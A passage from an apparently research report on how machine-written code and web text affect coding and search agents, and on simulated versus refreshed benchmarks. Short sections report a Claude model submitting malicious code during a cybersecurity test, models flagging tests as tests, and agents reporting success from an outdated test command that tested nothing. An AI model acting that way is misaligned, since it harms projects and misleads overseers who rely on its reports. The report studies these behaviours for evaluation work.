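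It isn't clear why Patel and colleagues found a loss in working code when Pan and colleagues did not. One possible explanation is that CodeThread exposes agents to more of the earlier machine-written code. It builds its first step around the benchmark task, while 78 of the 200 later tasks in SWE-Maintain change no file that an earlier developer patch had changed. But an exploratory analysis of SWE-Maintain suggests the opposite effect of exposure. When an agent's earlier change had touched functions that the next task needed, the agent was more likely to solve a task starting from its own code history that it had failed starting from the developers' history.

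Familiarity may be a better explanation. The human versions in CodeThread come from public repositories used in well-known benchmarks, so the models may have seen them in training, while the refilled functions are new. That would make the human code easier to work with for reasons unrelated to its quality. Running CodeThread on private code would test this. GPT-5's result also suggests that the loss varies between models.

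The evidence on human developers is more reassuring. *Echoes of AI* (2025), a randomised trial, found no reliable evidence that developers extend AI-assisted code more or less efficiently than other code. But the trial covered early coding assistants, and code a person wrote with an assistant may differ from code an agent wrote unsupervised.

### Clean and messy versions of the same project

Trivedi and Schmitt tested how code quality affects a coding agent. They work at SonarSource, which sells SonarQube, the code-analysis tool they used to define clean code. They prepared a cleaner and a messier version of each of six Java and Python codebases, with the same external behaviour. For three private SonarSource codebases, agents created the messier version by duplicating logic, adding dead code and merging small functions into large ones. Any round of edits that broke the tests was rejected.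 For three public projects, agents created the cleaner version by fixing problems that SonarQube had flagged. The messier versions had about 4 to 45 times as many flagged problems per line as the cleaner ones.

In the public projects, the messier version is the original code and agents produced the cleaner one, so "messier" doesn't mean "machine-written" here. The study shows the effect of changing code quality, regardless of who wrote the code.

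Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted each of 33 tasks ten times on a cleaner version of the code and ten times on a messier one, for 660 trials in all. It passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code, practically no difference. Scores this high left little room for clean code to help, so harder tasks might show an effect.

On cleaner code, the agent read 7.1% fewer tokens and wrote 8.5% fewer. (A token is a word or part of a word, and usage fees normally depend on the number of tokens.) It also returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. The 7.1% figure is an average of very different results. The agent read fewer tokens on the cleaner code in 16 of the 27 main tasks and more in the other 11, with changes ranging from −47% to +44%.

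Splitting up code helps an agent when it makes the relevant part easier to find, which a SonarQube score doesn't measure directly. In commons-bcel, a library for working with Java programs, the cleanup replaced two functions of several hundred lines with short ones that call named helpers. The agent could then search for the right helper by name, and it used 35% fewer input tokens. In genie, a system for running computing jobs, the cleanup left the central logic alone and added helpers around it. The agent had more places to look and used 8% more input tokens.

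SonarSource benefits from the finding that clean code saves money, and outsiders can't inspect the three private codebases. But the company would presumably also have preferred clean code to improve the pass rate, and Trivedi and Schmitt report that it didn't.

Outdated instructions can cause similar hidden problems. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) tested files that tell agents how to work in a project. Agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whether or not a line in the file was out of date. But when the file contained an outdated test command, they almost always ran it. The command tested nothing, yet the result was reported as a success. An evaluation that records only whether the agent fixed the bug would miss this.

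### Many changes in a row

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when agents keep extending their own programs. The benchmark has 36 problems, divided into 196 checkpoints. An agent starts each problem with an empty folder, and at each checkpoint it sees only the new requirements and its existing code. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files and later adds other languages and more complex search patterns. An agent that writes the first version only for Python must then rewrite much of it.

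The benchmark uses two measures of code quality. *Erosion* is the share of a program's complexity that sits in very complex functions. Each function f gets a mass of

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

where CC is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through the function, and SLOC is its number of lines of code. Erosion is the total mass of functions with a CC above 10, divided by the mass of all functions.

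Suppose a program has one function with a CC of 20 and 100 lines, which gives it a mass of 200. It also has ten small functions, each with a CC of 4, 25 lines and a mass of 20. Erosion is 200 / 400, or 0.50. If an agent puts a new feature into the big function, raising it to a CC of 30 and 144 lines, erosion rises to 360 / 560, or 0.64. If the agent writes three more small functions instead, erosion falls to 200 / 460, or 0.43.

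*Verbosity* is the fraction of lines that either match a list of wasteful patterns or duplicate other code.

| | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| 473 human repositories | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Agents' code, all checkpoints | 0.68 | 0.44 |

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and in 53% of the human repositories. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of having agents write the code. Orlanski and colleagues based their list of wasteful patterns partly on agent-written code, so it may miss habits that are more common among people. The agents were also writing small new programs, while many of the human repositories are mature projects. A fairer comparison would have people solve the same 36 problems.

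No agent in the original study completed a whole problem. GPT-5.5 had the highest strict pass rate, at 14.8% (29 of 196 checkpoints). To count, a checkpoint had to pass all its own tests and those of every earlier checkpoint. The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page includes newer models, but the highest strict rate has risen only to 16.3% (32 of 196), for GPT-6 Astra.

| Model and reasoning effort | Strict pass rate | Core pass rate | Erosion | Verbosity |
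|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 71.9% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 66.3% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 |

The core rate counts only tests of features that the requirements state or show explicitly. The strict rate is much lower, partly because one early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail. Without the tests from earlier checkpoints, GPT-6 Astra passes 31.6%.

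At extra high effort, GPT-6 Astra's code is less verbose than code in the average human repository, but still more eroded. Changing the effort setting affects verbosity and erosion about as much as switching models does, so test designers who include AI-written code should record the model, the effort setting and the prompt.

### Failing tests, messy code and cost

| Experiment | Versions compared | Effect on success |
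|---|---|---|
| SWE-Maintain | Developers' changes and the agent's own | 5.6 points lower on the agent's own, mostly because of failing tests |
| CodeThread | Human functions and refilled ones that pass the same tests | 5.5 points lower on refilled functions |
| Minimal pairs | Cleaner and messier code | No clear difference |
| SlopCodeBench | None, since every agent extends only its own program | Not measured |

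Errors in inherited code clearly hurt later work, but the evidence that untidiness does is much weaker. Trivedi and Schmitt found no effect of cleanliness on success. In SlopCodeBench, a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid lowered GPT-5.5's erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but its strict pass rate also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. If messy code had been the main reason for failure, the cleaner programs should have been easier to extend. This evidence is indirect, because the prompt may have hurt the agent's performance in other ways, such as by distracting it from the requirements.

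The CodeThread result is compatible with this, because the only feature of the code that predicted failure there was a difference in behaviour. For example, a function that returns an empty value instead of raising an error may look tidy, but the existing tests don't cover the case that matters later.

Messy code may still make the work more expensive. Trivedi and Schmitt's token savings suggest this, although they were small and uneven. In SWE-Maintain, on tasks agents solved both ways, they used about 3% more tokens when building on their own earlier changes than on the developers' versions, but the interval around that estimate includes zero. A small difference is unsurprising after only one or two changes, because the developers' versions had a median of just 17 lines. In SlopCodeBench, which adds features to a program over as many as eight rounds, the average cost per checkpoint more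 than doubled from the first to the last. But the programs were also growing and their requirements were changing, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from bad code.

The null result for working code in SWE-Maintain therefore may not hold for a codebase that agents have maintained for years. The loss in SWE-Maintain grew between the second and third tasks, but two points aren't enough to tell whether it would keep growing or level off.

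### What kind of AI code to add

Newly generated code is a poor model of the AI code in a real project, because people review, repair and delete some of it. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) used automatic code checkers on 302,600 commits that five AI assistants had made or helped make in 6,299 GitHub repositories. It then checked whether each problem a commit introduced was still there in the latest version of the project.

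| Type of problem | Number introduced | Share of all problems |
|---|---|---|
| Code smells, such as unused variables | 432,748 | 89.3% |
| Correctness problems, such as undefined variables | 28,931 | 6.0% |
| Security problems, such as unsafe file paths | 22,687 | 4.7% |

Only 9.1% of the commits introduced any detectable problem, but those that did introduced an average of 17.5. A simulated codebase would therefore be more realistic if most of the added code had no flagged problems and a few places had many, rather than if the same total were spread as one small flaw in every function.

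About 22.7% of the problems were still present in the latest version, so code for a projected environment should go through some form of review and repair before the test starts. AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they introduced, but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they removed. Adding AI code may well make a codebase less secure, even when it doesn't make it messier.

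A manual check confirmed about 86% of the flagged problems, so these figures include some error. Liu and colleagues did not run the same analysis on human commits, so their results don't show whether people would have done better. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, 2026) did compare agents with people and found that agents often miss chances to reuse existing code, which makes their pull requests more redundant. Code added to a simulated codebase should be redundant in the same way.

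Results also differ by agent. The share of commits with problems ranged from 7.5% for GitHub Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini, though people may use these tools for different kinds of work. Khosravani and Mockus found that developers undid Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human ones, and OpenHands' commits 34% more often. A codebase filled with one agent's code therefore doesn't represent AI code in general.

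### A test that varies the machine-written share

No published experiment seems to have raised the machine-written share of a codebase in steps. Pan and colleagues say they did not study mixed histories of human and agent changes. Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, plan to have agents redo old bug fixes in established open-source projects, then compare how quality changes from release to release in the human-driven and agent-driven histories. They will use only commits from before 2021 to keep AI-written code out of the human version. Their plan does not include intermediate shares of agent-written code, and they have not yet reported results.

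The obvious way to create a mixture would be to replay a project's history and give agents, say, a quarter of the commits. This soon runs into the problem from parse_crontab, because the later human commits were written for the developers' version and may not work on top of an agent's. CodeThread's method of emptying and refilling functions is more practical, since every function keeps its name and inputs. An experiment could work like this:

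1. Choose projects with good tests and little or no AI code. Private projects are best, because models can't have memorised them.
2. Put the functions in random order and have an agent refill the first 10%, then 25%, 50% and finally all of them. A function that is machine-written at one step stays so at the next.
3. After each step, run the project's tests and have the agent repair any function that fails.
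4. Give an agent the same set of new tasks at 0% and at every later step.
5. For each task, record which functions the reference solution runs and which ones the agent opens, and calculate how many of them are machine-written.

The last step provides the equivalent of an exposure share, which would show whether success depends on the whole codebase or only on the code a task involves. Repeating the experiment with a different random order would show how much the choice of functions matters. More steps at the low end make sense for older projects, which are still mostly human-written.

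Several controls would help to explain a drop in success:

| Control | What it would separate |
|---|---|
| Run the 0% version twice | Ordinary variation between runs |
| Include tasks that involve only untouched functions | Effects of the added code and unrelated differences |
| Have programmers refill some of the functions | Machine authorship and replacement in general |
| Have another model refill the functions | A model's own code and other machine code |
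| Skip the repairs in one series | Failing tests and working but awkward code |

Having programmers rewrite functions is the most expensive control, but without it, a drop in agents' performance could mean that any rewritten function fits less well with the rest of the project. The programmers would only need to rewrite a sample. The series without repairs should have a realistic failure rate, because the two-thirds rate in SWE-Maintain would make it a stress test.

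The main outcomes should be whether the agent completes the new task and whether all earlier tests still pass. Tracking tokens, money and repeated visits to the same files would show extra effort that the success rate doesn't measure. Having the agent make ten changes in a row at each step would also be useful, since damage may build up slowly.

Such a test would be large but affordable for a well-funded team. In SWE-Maintain, the stricter measure of success differed between the two histories in about 21% of pairs. At that rate, detecting a five-point drop with 80% probability takes about 640 pairs of runs, or more if results within a project resemble each other. Testing five shares would require about 3,200 runs. At around 4 million tokens per task, the average that Trivedi and Schmitt cite for a standard benchmark, the runs would use nearly 13 billion tokens, close to SlopCodeBench's recorded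 total of 13.2 billion. The controls would add to this, but a team with a smaller budget could drop some of the intermediate shares.

Refilled functions still sit inside a structure that people designed, so even the 100% version would not represent a project that agents had planned from the start. To test such projects, researchers could extend SlopCodeBench by having people and agents each write the first few checkpoints of the same problems, then having the same agents continue from both versions. This would also add the human comparison that SlopCodeBench lacks.

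## Do simulated futures predict drift better than refreshed benchmarks?

Nobody has shown that simulated futures predict drift better than refreshed benchmarks, and no published experiment seems to have built a simulated environment, waited for the real one to arrive and compared the two. Related research on images and language gives mixed evidence, and a system's performance on artificial changes has often been a poor guide to its performance on natural ones. Refreshed benchmarks avoid this problem because they use real material, but they can only measure a change after it has happened.

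### How refreshed benchmarks work

Developers refresh benchmarks mainly to stop models from answering from memory. If a question and its answer were in a model's training data, a correct answer proves little. New questions avoid this problem until someone trains a model on them.

*LiveBench* (2024) takes its questions from recent mathematics competitions, research papers, news articles and datasets, and software can check every answer. Each update replaces about a sixth of the questions, so the whole set turns over roughly every six months. The second update replaced 132 of 1,000 questions.

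LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests and records the date of each contest, so testers can choose problems that appeared after a model's training data ends. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) uses these dates to estimate how much a model gains from having seen older problems. A drop in its pass rate after the cutoff date isn't enough evidence, because later contests are also harder. The paper therefore subtracts the drop over the same period for models with cutoffs well outside it:

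leakage = drop for the tested model − drop for the other models

If the tested model fell from 60% to 45% and the others fell from 50% to 42% (invented figures), leakage would account for 7 of the 15 points the tested model lost.

Two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench, turn recent GitHub issues into repair tasks. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) describes an agent that sets up the software each project needs and runs the project's tests, so tasks can be added without manual work. *SWE-rebench* (2025) runs every model in the same simple agent program with the same prompt, so that differences in score come from the models.

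Not all of these benchmarks are still being refreshed. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, reports that LiveCodeBench's latest release stops at April 2025. Vals AI, a testing company, no longer runs LiveCodeBench on new models because scores had reached 90.5% (*LiveCodeBench*, 2026). SWE-rebench is more active, with 860 tasks listed as of June (Andriushchenko, *SWE-rebench leaderboard*, 2026). AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* (2026) reports that it has moved from small monthly updates to larger batches.

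| Benchmark | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| LiveBench | In use, with results for 58 models in *Position* (2026), a paper on state-of-the-art claims |
| LiveCodeBench | No problems after April 2025 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Last public set covers July to September 2025 |
| SWE-bench-Live | Still adding tasks |
| SWE-rebench | Still adding tasks, in larger batches |

Refreshing a benchmark can change a study's conclusion. Kadam tested ten methods for improving AI-written code on HumanEval+, an older fixed set of short programming tasks. On the two most accurate models, almost every method made the code less correct, by up to 9.94 percentage points. On LiveCodeBench Pro contests held after all the models' training cutoffs, no method had a statistically clear effect on correctness. Kadam concludes that much of the loss was specific to HumanEval+, which the models had probably seen in training.

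### What a new score can't explain

A new edition of a benchmark often changes more than the date of its tasks. On the SWE-rebench (2026) leaderboard, Kimi K2 Thinking rose from 43.8% in January to 57.4% in February, while Kimi K2.5 rose from 37.9% to 58.5% and overtook it. Most of this is probably unrelated to drift in the code. For the February edition, the organisers removed worked examples from the prompt, dropped a limit of 80 steps and told models the names of some functions that the tests would call. The edition also had only 57 problems, so the choice of problems alone gives each score a standard error of about six points.

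Refreshed questions can also leak during the test, because a search agent may find a benchmark's questions and answers online (Dammu, 2026, *Information-Seeking Agents in the Wild*). Using questions newer than the model's training data doesn't prevent this, so SWE-rebench turns off built-in web search for two of the commercial coding agents it tests.

Dammu's method makes successive editions of a benchmark easier to compare. A language model writes new questions from the same sections of a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts), and other models check the questions. The wording and reasoning steps can change while the mix of topics stays similar. This reduces the risk that a lower score only reflects harder questions.

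Whether a refreshed benchmark captures the drift that projected environments are meant to predict also depends on which part of the test is refreshed. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench mostly refresh the questions, which a model can answer without searching a collection of documents, so machine-written webpages could grow in number without changing their scores. SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench are a better guide to drift in codebases because their repair tasks come with recent versions of real projects, including any code that agents have already written there.

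### The two errors

Let M be a system's score in a given environment. Someone who uses today's refreshed score as a forecast makes an error of

refresh error = |M(today) − M(future)|

while someone who uses a projected environment makes an error of

projection error = |M(simulated) − M(future)|

A simulated future predicts better than a refreshed benchmark only if the simulation's error, which is its mismatch with the real future, is smaller than the refreshed benchmark's error, which is the amount of drift.

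Suppose, with invented scores, that a search agent gets 70% today and will get 62% in two years. Using today's score as the forecast gives a refresh error of 8 points. If the agent gets 58% in the simulation, the projection error is 4 points, so the simulation gives the better forecast. If it gets 50%, the projection error is 12 points, and today's score is the better forecast.

Any simulated score between 54% and 70% would be more accurate than the refreshed one here. In general, a simulation predicts better than a refreshed benchmark if the change it predicts is in the right direction and less than twice as large as the real change. This favours cautious forecasts, because a simulation that underestimates the drift is still an improvement. If the simulation that gave 50% had predicted half as large a drop, its forecast would have been 60%, with an error of 2 points.

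Even a perfect simulation of machine-written text can predict a model's future score less accurately than today's score does. Suppose a model scores 70% today, and machine-written text will lower its score by 3 points while better-organised websites raise it by 5. The simulation predicts 67%, but the real future score is 72%, which is closer to today's 70%. Most projected environments change only the machine-written material, so they forecast only one cause of drift.

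Besides today's score, the trend in refreshed scores for the same unchanged system can also serve as a forecast. If the agent got 74% two years ago and 70% now, a straight line predicts 66% in two years. That is 4 points too high, the same size error as the better simulation above. A projected environment should have to beat this forecast too, since the forecast takes much less work to make.

The comparison also depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. A benchmark refreshed last month has had little time to go out of date, so a company choosing a search agent for next month hardly needs a simulation. Simulations are more useful for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as which retriever to build a product around for two years. But the gap between the simulated and real futures probably also grows with time, as it did for projections of the share of machine-written content.

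### Predicting the score and predicting the winner

A forecast of the scores can be badly wrong and still identify the better system. In this invented example, the simulation is too pessimistic about both agents:

| Agent | Today | Simulated future | Real future |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 50% | 62% |
| B | 66% | 54% | 64% |

The projections are off by 12 and 10 points, while the refreshed scores are off by 8 and 2. But the simulation correctly ranks B above A, and today's scores rank A higher, so someone who only needs to choose between the agents would be better off with the simulation.

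The best data on how rankings change over time come from LongEval, a project that tests search systems on successive snapshots of real documents and queries. *LongEval at CLEF 2025* (Cancellieri, El-Ebshihy and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the French search engine Qwant. Teams built their systems with data from June 2022 to February 2023, then ran them on snapshots from March to August 2023. Users' clicks determined which documents counted as relevant.

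Scores fell for nearly every system between March and August, but the order hardly changed. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.893, so about 95% of pairs of systems stayed in the same order, ignoring ties. The March ranking therefore predicted the August ranking very well, and a simulation would have had little room to do better.

The sizes of the drops were less uniform. Plain BM25 fell from 0.282 to 0.254 on NDCG for the top ten results, a loss of 10%. A system that promoted documents people had clicked on in earlier months fell from 0.529 to 0.374, a loss of 29%, though it still beat BM25 easily. *LongEval at CLEF 2025* (2025), the plan for the 2025 tests, reports that in the 2024 round, rankings by score on two dates correlated highly, but rankings by relative drop did not. A simulation might help predict which system will lose the most, because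 a designer could guess that a system built on old clicks will get worse as pages are replaced.

Rankings aren't always this stable. In LongEval's test of scientific search, tau between late 2024 and January 2025 was only 0.500, so about a quarter of the pairs of systems changed order. Three versions of BM25 nearly tripled their scores and took the top places. The earlier period had only 99 test queries, so chance could explain part of the reshuffle. Neither test isolates the effect of machine-written text, and the Qwant snapshots date from the first year after ChatGPT's release, when the web contained much less such text than now.

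### The hindcast that nobody has run

A hindcast could compare the two errors without a two-year wait. Researchers would take webpages from before 2023, add machine-written text, and check whether a system's results on this mixture match its results on the later web. No published study appears to have done this, although the necessary archives exist.

Common Crawl is a suitable source. As Visokay and colleagues explain, an index lists every page in each snapshot, so researchers can draw random samples with known probabilities. Each snapshot also covers a short period, with a median of 13 days. A hindcast could work like this:

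1. Choose questions whose correct answers haven't changed since 2022, such as how Roman aqueducts worked. Otherwise outdated facts would count as drift.
2. For each question, collect relevant pages from a snapshot in late 2022, and use the same search rule to collect pages from August 2026.
3. Make copies of the 2022 collection with machine-written pages added.
4. Run the same model, retriever and prompt on the 2022, simulated and 2026 collections, with repeat runs to measure ordinary variation.
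5. Calculate the refresh error and the projection error for each system, and compare the rankings.

The seeding should come in two versions. A strict version would use only information and language models available in late 2022. A designer at that time might well have believed the forecast that up to 90% of content would be synthetic by 2026. An informed version would use the share of synthetic content that researchers later measured and the models people used between 2022 and 2026. If only the informed version predicts the 2026 results, the simulation works but its inputs are hard to forecast. If neither does, the simulation leaves out something important.

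Testing the 2026 collection again without the pages that a detector flags as machine-written would also help estimate how much of the real change came from machine text. The estimate would be rough, because detectors miss some machine-written pages and removing pages makes the collection smaller.

Comparing only the final scores could make a simulation look accurate by chance. A designer might add too much machine text but use a retriever that ranks that text too low, and the two mistakes could cancel out. The hindcast should therefore also compare exposure share, citation share and the variety of answers.

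Later information can also leak into a hindcast through search or the model's training. *FutureSim* (2026), which has agents forecast world events day by day, found that a commercial search service returned a page that gave away an answer before the simulated date. It switched to a stored archive of news articles, where agents can search only items dated on or before the simulated day. A hindcast of web search needs the same kind of archive, but this doesn't remove what a model learned in training. For questions with stable answers, that knowledge won't hint at the future, but it could hide the effect of worse documents. A closed-book run would show how serious this is. Models trained before 2023 avoid the problem, but they are much weaker than current ones.

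The researchers also know the later period and could adjust the simulation until it matches. To guard against this, they should settle the method on some topics and dates, then test it on others. The test should use several pairs of dates, because a single pair gives only one comparison per system. If the real drift is only a point or two, chance variation may hide which method predicted it better, even in a hindcast with 1,000 questions.

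LongEval could support a smaller version of this comparison now. Its Qwant collection starts in June 2022, before ChatGPT, and has real queries and relevance judgements. It ends in August 2023, so it can't test a forecast for a web with much more machine text.

### Do artificial changes resemble natural ones?

The best-known evidence that they often don't comes from image recognition. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 models on ordinary photographs, on photographs with artificial changes such as added noise or fog, and on new photographs that other researchers had collected. More accurate models tend to do better on every test, so the team measured "effective robustness", the accuracy a model has beyond what its ordinary accuracy predicts:

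ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is model f's accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the changed test, and β gives the usual acc₂ for a model with that acc₁. If models with 80% standard accuracy usually get 68% on the new photographs, one that gets 71% has an effective robustness of 3 points.

Robustness to artificial changes barely predicted robustness to new photographs. The correlation was 0.24 for changes such as noise, blur and simulated weather, which accounts for about 6% of the variation, and −0.05 for changes designed to fool the model. But accuracy on the standard test almost perfectly predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of that test. As in LongEval's web search, the current ranking predicted the next one well.

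Simulations could still be useful despite these findings. The poor correlation with noise and weather came from averaging many artificial changes, and Taori and colleagues found that some individual changes, such as brightness or blur, were better predictors. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) selects artificial changes systematically and reports that its selections predict natural robustness better than the usual sets. Designers of a projected environment could similarly choose the kinds of seeding that best reproduce past changes on the web, which again requires a hindcast.

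Work on language models is somewhat more encouraging. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) replaced Wikipedia passages in reading tests with later versions edited by volunteers. On one set of tests, smaller and older models lost at most about 1.5% of their score. On seven other sets, the average loss for 13 larger language models ranged from 3.9% to 22.2%.

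The researchers then retrained several of the smaller models on text with artificial changes, such as swapped characters or replaced words. This also made the models better at handling Wikipedia's real edits, in some cases more than training on real edits did. Artificial and natural changes therefore have something in common, at least for those models. But artificial changes that help in training don't necessarily make good forecasts, and Wu and colleagues leave the relation between robustness to artificial changes and robustness to natural ones to later research.

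Their error analysis is more directly useful to a designer. The size of an edit barely correlated with whether a model failed. Whether the edit touched the sentence containing the answer mattered more. That sentence was unchanged in 71.5% of the cases where the models stayed right, but in only 34.5% of the cases where a model went wrong. By analogy, a simulation with the correct share of machine-written content could still forecast poorly if it changes the wrong pages.

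Language models that imitate people also show a systematic error. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real ones on tasks where an agent helps a customer. The simulated users made the tasks too easy, which raised the agents' success rates, and gave uniformly positive feedback. Simulating machine-written webpages requires less imitation of people, because real webpages are often machine-written too. The simulations only have to imitate how people choose, edit and publish the text, but most of them leave that out.

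### Objections to the simulations

Critics often object that a simulation uses the wrong language models and an arbitrary share of machine-written text. Both objections are justified, but designers can partly address them. They can test text from several generations of models to see how much the choice of model matters, and vary the share of machine-written text to see how the results change. These tests show how wrong the forecast could be, but they don't make it correct.

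The objection that people and companies will adapt is harder to answer. In the test by Yu and colleagues, the ten original pages for each question stay the same for all twenty rounds. No publisher responds by writing better pages or blocking crawlers, and the ranker never changes. A real search engine would probably react if machine-written summaries filled four fifths of its results. Google already seems to favour human-written articles for the top position.

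Adaptation could make things worse as well as better. If search engines learn to demote cheap machine text, publishers may pay for text that is harder to detect, or aim their pages at AI tools with weaker filters. *CHASE*, in which website owners keep rewriting their pages to rank higher, is one of the few simulations to include such reactions. Designers could add a simple reaction to other tests, such as retraining the ranker every few rounds, and report results with and without it. But each added reaction requires more assumptions, which is why Druck and Smith left out other new content.

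The present web offers a rough check on the simulations. In January 2026, after more than three years of chatbots, few of their questions started out collapsed. In one experiment, 22% of pairs of answers were paraphrases of each other at the start and 89% at the end. So by then, any feedback on the real web had not produced anything close to the simulated result. This doesn't refute the simulation, because a round doesn't correspond to any particular length of time, and nobody knows how many of the starting documents were self-authored.

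A forecast can also turn out wrong because people act on it. If a company's product scores 50% in a simulation and the company then improves its retriever, the product may still score 70% two years later. The forecast may nevertheless have been right about the old system. To judge it fairly, someone has to keep the old system and run it again in the new environment.

### Models that recognise the test

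A simulated environment may predict a model's future behaviour poorly because a model behaves differently when it recognises a simulation. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute replayed a cybersecurity test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate may therefore overstate how much their behaviour in real use has improved.

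Seeded environments contain many clues that they are simulated. A model might notice that every page is about 100 words long, that a well-known search engine returns only unfamiliar sites, or that the laws in the articles don't exist. It could then read more sceptically than it would on the real web, which would make the simulated score too high. The effect may be small for plain factual questions, since a model has little reason to answer them differently in a test. The problem is more serious for tests of honesty or harmful behaviour.

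Comparing a seeded run with an unseeded one removes this effect only if the model recognises both as tests equally often. Researchers can check this by counting how often its reasoning mentions a test at each share of machine-written content. If the count rises with the share, part of the change in score may come from recognition. A flat count doesn't rule this out, because a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. Refreshed benchmarks have the same weakness to some degree, because a GitHub repair task in a standard test program looks like a test even if the issue is new. But their webpages and code are real, so they contain fewer clues.

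### Honesty and harmful actions

Experiments with added machine text have measured accuracy, the variety of answers and sources, and, for code, the cost of the work. No published experiment seems to have measured whether a model becomes less honest or takes more harmful actions as the share of machine-written text rises. Refreshed benchmarks don't measure this either. *LiveBench* initially covered mathematics, coding, reasoning, data analysis, instruction following and language comprehension, and the two live coding benchmarks measure whether a repair works.

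The closest results come from stress tests. Yang and colleagues found that agents that adopted a wrong result rarely warned users, and DeepStress recorded whether agents admitted that they didn't know. Both tests varied the reliability of the information but not the share written by machines. The results suggest that agents could become less honest if false sources become more common, but they give no reason to expect the same effect from accurate machine-written pages.

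A seeded test of honesty would be fairly easy to build. Researchers could take an existing question-answering test, raise the share of machine-written sources in steps, and check whether the agent reports conflicts between sources, claims to have checked something it never opened, or presents several copies of one article as independent evidence. To test for harmful actions, they could give a coding agent a project whose machine-written documentation recommends an unsafe shortcut, such as turning off a security check. A control run would put the same recommendation in human-written documentation, since the advice itself could lead the agent to take the shortcut, whoever wrote it.

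Measuring rare behaviour takes many more runs than measuring accuracy. If an agent takes no harmful action in 1,000 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. To detect an increase from 0.1% to 0.2% with 80% probability, researchers would need about 23,500 runs in each environment. They would need fewer runs if they started with behaviour that is already common, such as missing warnings, and used situations that make harmful actions more likely. Tests in those situations would again be stress tests, so they would show whether machine text makes a difference but wouldn't give a realistic rate of harmful actions.

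### Using each refresh to correct the simulation

Refreshed benchmarks and projected environments work better together, because each refresh provides real data for checking earlier forecasts. The procedure could be:

1. At each refresh, run an unchanged reference system on the new material and record its score.
2. Measure the current machine-written share, collect real examples of machine text, and estimate how strongly search engines favour it.
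3. Update the simulation with these measurements and publish forecasts for fixed dates, such as 6, 12 and 24 months ahead.
4. When each date arrives, compare the forecast with the real score, with the old score and with a straight-line trend.

After a few rounds, the past errors show how much weight the simulation deserves. The forecast is then

forecast = today's score + k × (simulated score − today's score)

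With k = 0 the forecast is simply today's score, and with k = 1 it is the simulated one. The value that would have worked best so far, by least squares, is

k = sum of (simulated change × real change) / sum of (simulated change)²

Suppose, again with invented figures, that two past simulations predicted drops of 12 and 6 points and the real drops were 6 and 4. Then k is (72 + 24) / (144 + 36), or 0.53. For the agent that scores 70% today and 50% in the simulation, the forecast becomes about 59%, closer to the real 62% than either score. Two past forecasts are far too few to estimate k reliably, so a small k would be wise at first.

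Keeping an unchanged reference system is the part of this plan that current benchmarks handle worst. On the SWE-rebench leaderboard for February 2026, only 34 of 97 entries have a score, because the organisers stop testing older models. Companies also withdraw old models from sale, but anyone can store an open-weight model and run it again years later. The test program has to stay the same too. When organisers improve it, as SWE-rebench did in February, they should run the reference system under both the old and new rules so that the change doesn't look like drift.

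The cost would be manageable for search. Druck and Smith often paid $5 or more per question for a simulation. At that rate, 500 questions would cost at least $2,500 for each design and refresh. Six-month forecasts would allow up to four checks in two years, enough to catch a simulation that keeps exaggerating. Some forecasts should cover the full two years from the start, because publishers and search engines would have more time to adapt and a simulation that succeeds at six months could still fail later.
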